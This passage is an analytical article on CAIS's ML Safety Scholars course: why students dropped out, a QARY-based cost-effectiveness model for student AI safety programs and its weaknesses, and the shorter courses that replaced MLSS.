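Woodside does not say how many women enrolled, but the women's percentages in his table fit whole numbers of people if there were 30, which would leave 74 men among the 104 students. In the survey, 12 graduates described themselves as women, 49 as men and two as nonbinary or other. Depending on how staff had classified those two, 16 to 18 of the 30 women left (53 to 60 percent), compared with 23 to 25 of the 74 men (about a third).

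These numbers give an odds ratio of only about 2.2 to 3.3. The published 5.5 may be higher because Woodside's analysis adjusted for other factors, such as earlier courses, but he does not explain how he calculated it. The reconstruction is also inexact because three rows of the table do not add up. With 30 women and 74 men, the percentages imply that 10 students wanted to do other things (the published total is 12), 12 found the course too demanding (published as 8) and 9 had plagiarized (published as 8). Women do seem to have left considerably more often than men, but the 5.5 figure deserves little weight.

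The reasons for the gap are even less certain. Woodside points to other commitments, personal, family or health problems, and a higher rate of detected plagiarism among women. But the reconstruction suggests the plagiarism figures are based on about five women and four men, so one or two cases could change the comparison. Among graduates, women's grades did not differ significantly from men's. Woodside thinks he should have offered extensions more actively and spent more time following up with students who were falling behind, especially women. In November 2022 he was still interviewing students and analyzing why they had left.

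### Changes Woodside would make

Woodside would give every student a few late days to use for any reason, with further extensions for health, personal or family problems. This would probably help most with the problems he describes, because students could take extra time without having to ask. He also suggests giving each student a dedicated TA who checks in every week. During the course, TAs contacted students about missing assignments, when the students were already behind.

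TARA tried to reduce dropout by charging participants a bond of 150 Australian dollars and paying back 165 if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completed a project. MLSS already offered a much larger reward for finishing, and 41 students left anyway, so a deposit would probably have helped them less than extra time or support.

His largest proposed change is to drop the two weeks on basic machine learning and spend longer on deep learning and ML safety. This would suit the graduates, many of whom had studied machine learning before, but perhaps not the beginners the program was also meant to serve. Beginners would have to learn the basics elsewhere or start with deep learning, which students already found too fast. CAIS chose a narrower audience for its next course. Its *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*, from September 2022, required applicants to know deep learning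 already and asked for at least five hours a week.

One graduate told Woodside that the course's difficulty was "a very positive thing" and should stay. Another wanted the organizers to make more changes between runs of the program and fewer during them, even if some students were dissatisfied in the first couple of weeks.

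## The cost-effectiveness estimate, the successors and the alumni

In July 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presented a model, built for CAIS, of how much safety research four student programs produce per dollar. The estimate for MLSS was 19 units of research per $1 million, compared with 140 for a student group at a top university and 340 for small research stipends for undergraduates. CAIS had stopped running MLSS by then.

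### The unit of research

The modelers count in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field, working at peak productivity. The research is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. An hour of a professor's work counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a PhD student's work counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. CAIS rates research on trojans as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and rates some other topics at zero.

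The modelers add up each participant's research over the 60 years after the program starts:

QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

S is the value of the person's likely job compared with a scientist's, and A is research ability. The integral contains the hours of research (h), the relevance of the topic (r), productivity compared with the person's peak (p), the discount for later work (d) and the chance that the person is still working in AI (k). A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it.

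The cost-effectiveness estimate begins with an imaginary program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist who works on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the program, each would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. If later work counts as much as earlier work, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

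### From 64 QARYs to 6.4

The modelers then replaced these simple assumptions with estimates for each real program, a few at a time:

| Assumptions included so far | MLSS, QARYs | MLSS, per $1 million | Student group, per $1 million | Undergraduate stipends, per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 64 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career prospects | 90 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
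| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 6.4 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The first row uses a budget of $330,000 for MLSS, nearly all of it for costs that rise with the number of students. At 1.16 QARYs per student, 64 QARYs corresponds to about 55 students, slightly fewer than the 63 who graduated, at about $6,000 each.

For the second row, the modelers estimated the chances that a participant would seriously pursue technical safety work, get into a top PhD program and find a job at a well-known research institution. These estimates raised the MLSS figure by about 40 percent. Over a 58-year career, 90 QARYs equals the work of only about 1.6 scientists from the whole class. This is an average over many possible outcomes, and a single graduate who became a professor would count as ten scientists.

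The third row adjusts for research ability and relevance. The modelers put the average research ability of MLSS participants at about 0.9 times that of the field, which alone would lower the result, so the rise from 90 to 340 must come from relevance. They expected the course to move some students toward topics that CAIS values more highly than adversarial robustness. Together, the two adjustments multiplied the MLSS figure by less than four and the figure for undergraduate stipends by about seven.

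The last row cuts the MLSS figure by a factor of about 53, mostly because the students' research is many years away. The modelers value research 20 percent less for each year it is delayed, so a year of work done t years from now is worth 0.8ᵗ of a year of work today. That is about 0.17 for work done 8 years from now and about 0.01 for work done 20 years from now.

In the imaginary program, each student did 58 years of research, starting in year 2. The discount cuts the value of those years twentyfold, to 0.8² / −ln(0.8), or about 2.9 years. A student who started in year 8, perhaps after a PhD, would do 52 years of research, and the discount would cut their value nearly seventyfold, to about 0.75 of a year today. Lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI reduce the figure further. The student group's figure fell by a factor of only about 20 in this step, because some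 members were PhD students who would soon be doing research.

After all these steps, each of the 55 or so MLSS students adds about 0.12 QARYs, or just under six weeks of an average scientist's work today.

### Why MLSS scored low

According to the modelers, MLSS was hurt most by its relatively small effect on the relevance of participants' later research. They assumed that, without either program, MLSS students and members of the student group would have gone on to equally relevant work, but they expected the student group to change its members' research more.

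A small change is plausible because most graduates already knew about AI safety before the course, but the modelers do not say whether they used the graduate survey.

Cost also counted against MLSS. The stipends in the model are CAIS's student scholarships, which CAIS describes as $2,000 awards for students who have already found a mentor for safety research. MLSS cost about three times as much per student and took people at an earlier stage.

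The modelers also compared the programs with paying researchers directly. Funding a PhD student for five years to study trojans would cost $250,000 and yield 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per $1 million, nearly twice the figure for MLSS. This is a demanding comparison because they assumed the student has ten times the average ability in the field and would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. A student of average ability would yield only 3.5 QARYs per $1 million, and the figure for MLSS would be more than five times as high. The estimate of 35 is therefore of little use to a funder who cannot reliably pick out exceptional PhD students.

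### How reliable the estimate is

The modelers describe most of their inputs as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted to be consistent with one another. The starting values came from surveys of people who run such programs and from CAIS staff. The MLSS budget is also a model input, not an audited figure. It is believable, since full stipends for 63 graduates would have come to about $284,000, leaving some $46,000 for the TAs and other costs.

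The modelers tried large changes to their guesses about labor costs, fixed costs, job prospects and the value of scientists compared with other researchers. Each changed the cost-effectiveness of MLSS by less than a factor of about three. That is too little to close the gap with the student group, which is seven times as cost-effective as MLSS in the model, or with the stipends, which are 18 times as cost-effective.

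Relevance matters far more, since the modelers say that two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a program's result by a factor of a thousand. MLSS's low score depends mainly on how much the course changed what students would work on, which nobody had measured. The relevance weights are also CAIS's own, so someone who disagrees with its research priorities could get a very different ranking from the same students.

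The discount rate has a large effect on the totals. At 20 percent, it cuts the imaginary program's benefit by a factor of 20, compared with about 7.5 at 10 percent and about 42 at 30 percent. The modelers defend 20 percent because new research areas often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence. They suggest that if work on understanding the internals of neural networks had started a year earlier, the area might now have 20 percent more researchers. They accept that others might prefer later research, because the most useful safety work may require studying more advanced models.

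This disagreement has little effect on the ranking of the student programs, because most of them would produce researchers at about the same time. It matters more when comparing MLSS with funding someone who can start today, where a lower discount rate would favor MLSS.

CAIS also had an interest in the results, since two of the four programs were its own, and one of them, the student scholarships, ranked first. The Atlas Fellowship, an outside program for high school students, ranked last with 4.7 QARYs per $1 million. Its main organizers had been too busy to discuss the inputs, though the modelers say they leaned toward optimism about outside programs when they were very unsure. The low score for MLSS hardly served CAIS's interests, but it did little harm because CAIS had already replaced the course.

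The model leaves out every benefit except technical research. A graduate who went into AI policy would count for nothing, however useful the work.

Readers had trouble following parts of the calculation. One asked how a single scientist funded for a year could produce 84 QARYs. The answer was that the imaginary scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which makes 100, and discounting and productivity bring this down to 84. For the PhD student, the reply gave a rough calculation:

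100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (value compared with a scientist) × 5 years × 0.5 (discount) = 12.5

Correcting the rounded numbers was supposed to bring this figure to 8.4, close to the published 8.7. Oliver Z, who worked at CAIS, defended the factor of 0.1, arguing that few PhD graduates become research scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations.

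Other questions got no reply. One reader found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. Another asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which from evidence such as feedback surveys, and whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results. Without an answer about the inputs, it is hard to know whether anything the MLSS students did or reported affected their program's score.

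### The end of the program

In his November 2022 retrospective, Woodside expected another MLSS and thought it could be better than the first. On May 1, 2023, a reader asked under the original announcement by TW123 and colleagues whether the program would run that summer. Woodside replied that it would not, but gave no reason. Two months later, the cost-effectiveness post described MLSS as "discontinued" and superseded by Introduction to ML Safety. CAIS expected the newer course to be more cost-effective but did not include it in the model.

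FTX, the exchange behind the fund that had paid for MLSS, collapsed days after the retrospective appeared. Neither Woodside nor CAIS publicly gave the collapse as a reason for ending the program. CAIS had started moving to a shorter course in September, before FTX failed. The Open Philanthropy grant it received in November was more than 15 times the MLSS budget in the model, so a lack of money is not an obvious explanation. The collapse may still have made a second MLSS harder to fund.

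### The shorter course

The Center for AI Safety described the first run of Introduction to ML Safety, in fall 2022, as an abridged version of MLSS. The new course kept the safety lectures and dropped the machine learning and deep learning material.

| Course | Length | Hours a week | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLSS, summer 2022 | 10 weeks | 30–40 | $4,500 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, fall 2022 | 8 weeks | At least 5 | $1,000 |
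| Introduction to ML Safety, spring 2023 | 8 weeks | At least 5 | $500 |
| Introduction to ML Safety, summer 2023 | 8 weeks | 5–10 | $500 |

The fall course took five hours a week and 40 hours in all, compared with 300 or more for MLSS, so a student could fit it around a degree or a job. The fall stipend was up to $25 an hour, higher than the MLSS rate. However, CAIS could pay it only to people eligible to work in the United States, and almost half of the MLSS graduates had been outside the country.

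The new course fixed one of the weaknesses Woodside had found in MLSS. CAIS recruited facilitators with a strong background in deep learning and AI safety and paid them about $30 an hour to lead sections. It also offered separate tracks for newcomers to AI safety and for people who already knew the arguments about existential risk.

Spring applicants needed to be familiar with deep learning, for example from a college course, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety*. The course listing, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure of their preparation. A commenter on the spring announcement who had helped design the course recommended it for learning about current safety research and how to read papers.

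People without the background again had to study the first half of the material on their own. For the summer run, the Center for AI Safety recommended the MIT course followed by the Michigan or New York University lectures, the same public courses that MLSS had used. In May 2023, Woodside similarly advised a reader looking for an equivalent program to take an online machine-learning course and then Introduction to ML Safety.

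The two runs in 2023 together introduced about 100 students, researchers and engineers to AI safety, according to Center for AI Safety (2023). About as many people enrolled in MLSS, but they each received far more teaching.

There is no clear sign that the course ran again after summer 2023. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's project list still included Introduction to ML Safety but not MLSS, even among past projects. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy of the course website in March 2026. The copy has the lectures and assignments, and a form for people interested in "the next semester". Anyone can still study the material, but an open form is weak evidence that CAIS plans to teach it again.

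### CAIS's later teaching

CAIS's next course was for a broader audience. It was free, online and based on Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which draws on engineering, economics and other fields and requires no technical background. Center for AI Safety (2024) reports that the course had 240 participants that year, more than twice as many as MLSS. Center for AI Safety's *The Transition* (2025) announced another session for February to May 2025.

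A later session ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and took about five hours a week. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to apply, noting that AI might affect the balance of power between countries.

By November 2026, the website for the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) was directing visitors to a free Coursera course. The course is a shorter, updated version of the book, with three modules on what AI can do, its main risks and how to govern it. CAIS can reach many more people this way, but it no longer appears to offer beginners a paid summer of technical study.

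### What became of the graduates

Woodside called the follow-up survey he planned for spring 2023 "the real test of our program", but he does not appear to have published results. His retrospective links to a list of graduates and their final projects, and he described everyone on it as a potentially great candidate for an entry-level job in AI safety. There seems to be no public account of how many got such jobs or whether any projects led to published research.

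The closest thing to evidence about later careers is a set of anonymous end-of-course comments that Woodside selected because they stood out to him. One graduate was planning an ML safety reading group at their university and said this would not have happened without MLSS. Another thought the course had advanced their knowledge of AI safety by at least a year, and a third said it had "definitely altered the course of my career". One was still fairly unsure whether they were suited to technical research. The comment about the reading group is the most informative because it describes a definite plan that the graduate credited to the course, though it doesn't show whether the group ever met.

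Even a completed survey in spring 2023 would have come too early to test the cost-effectiveness model. MLSS graduates who were then in their first year of university would normally finish a four-year degree in 2026, and those who went straight into a PhD would probably not become research scientists until the 2030s. A survey now could at least show how many graduates have entered PhD programs or taken safety jobs. To estimate how much of that was due to the course, CAIS would also need to find out what happened to similar applicants among the more than 300 it turned away.
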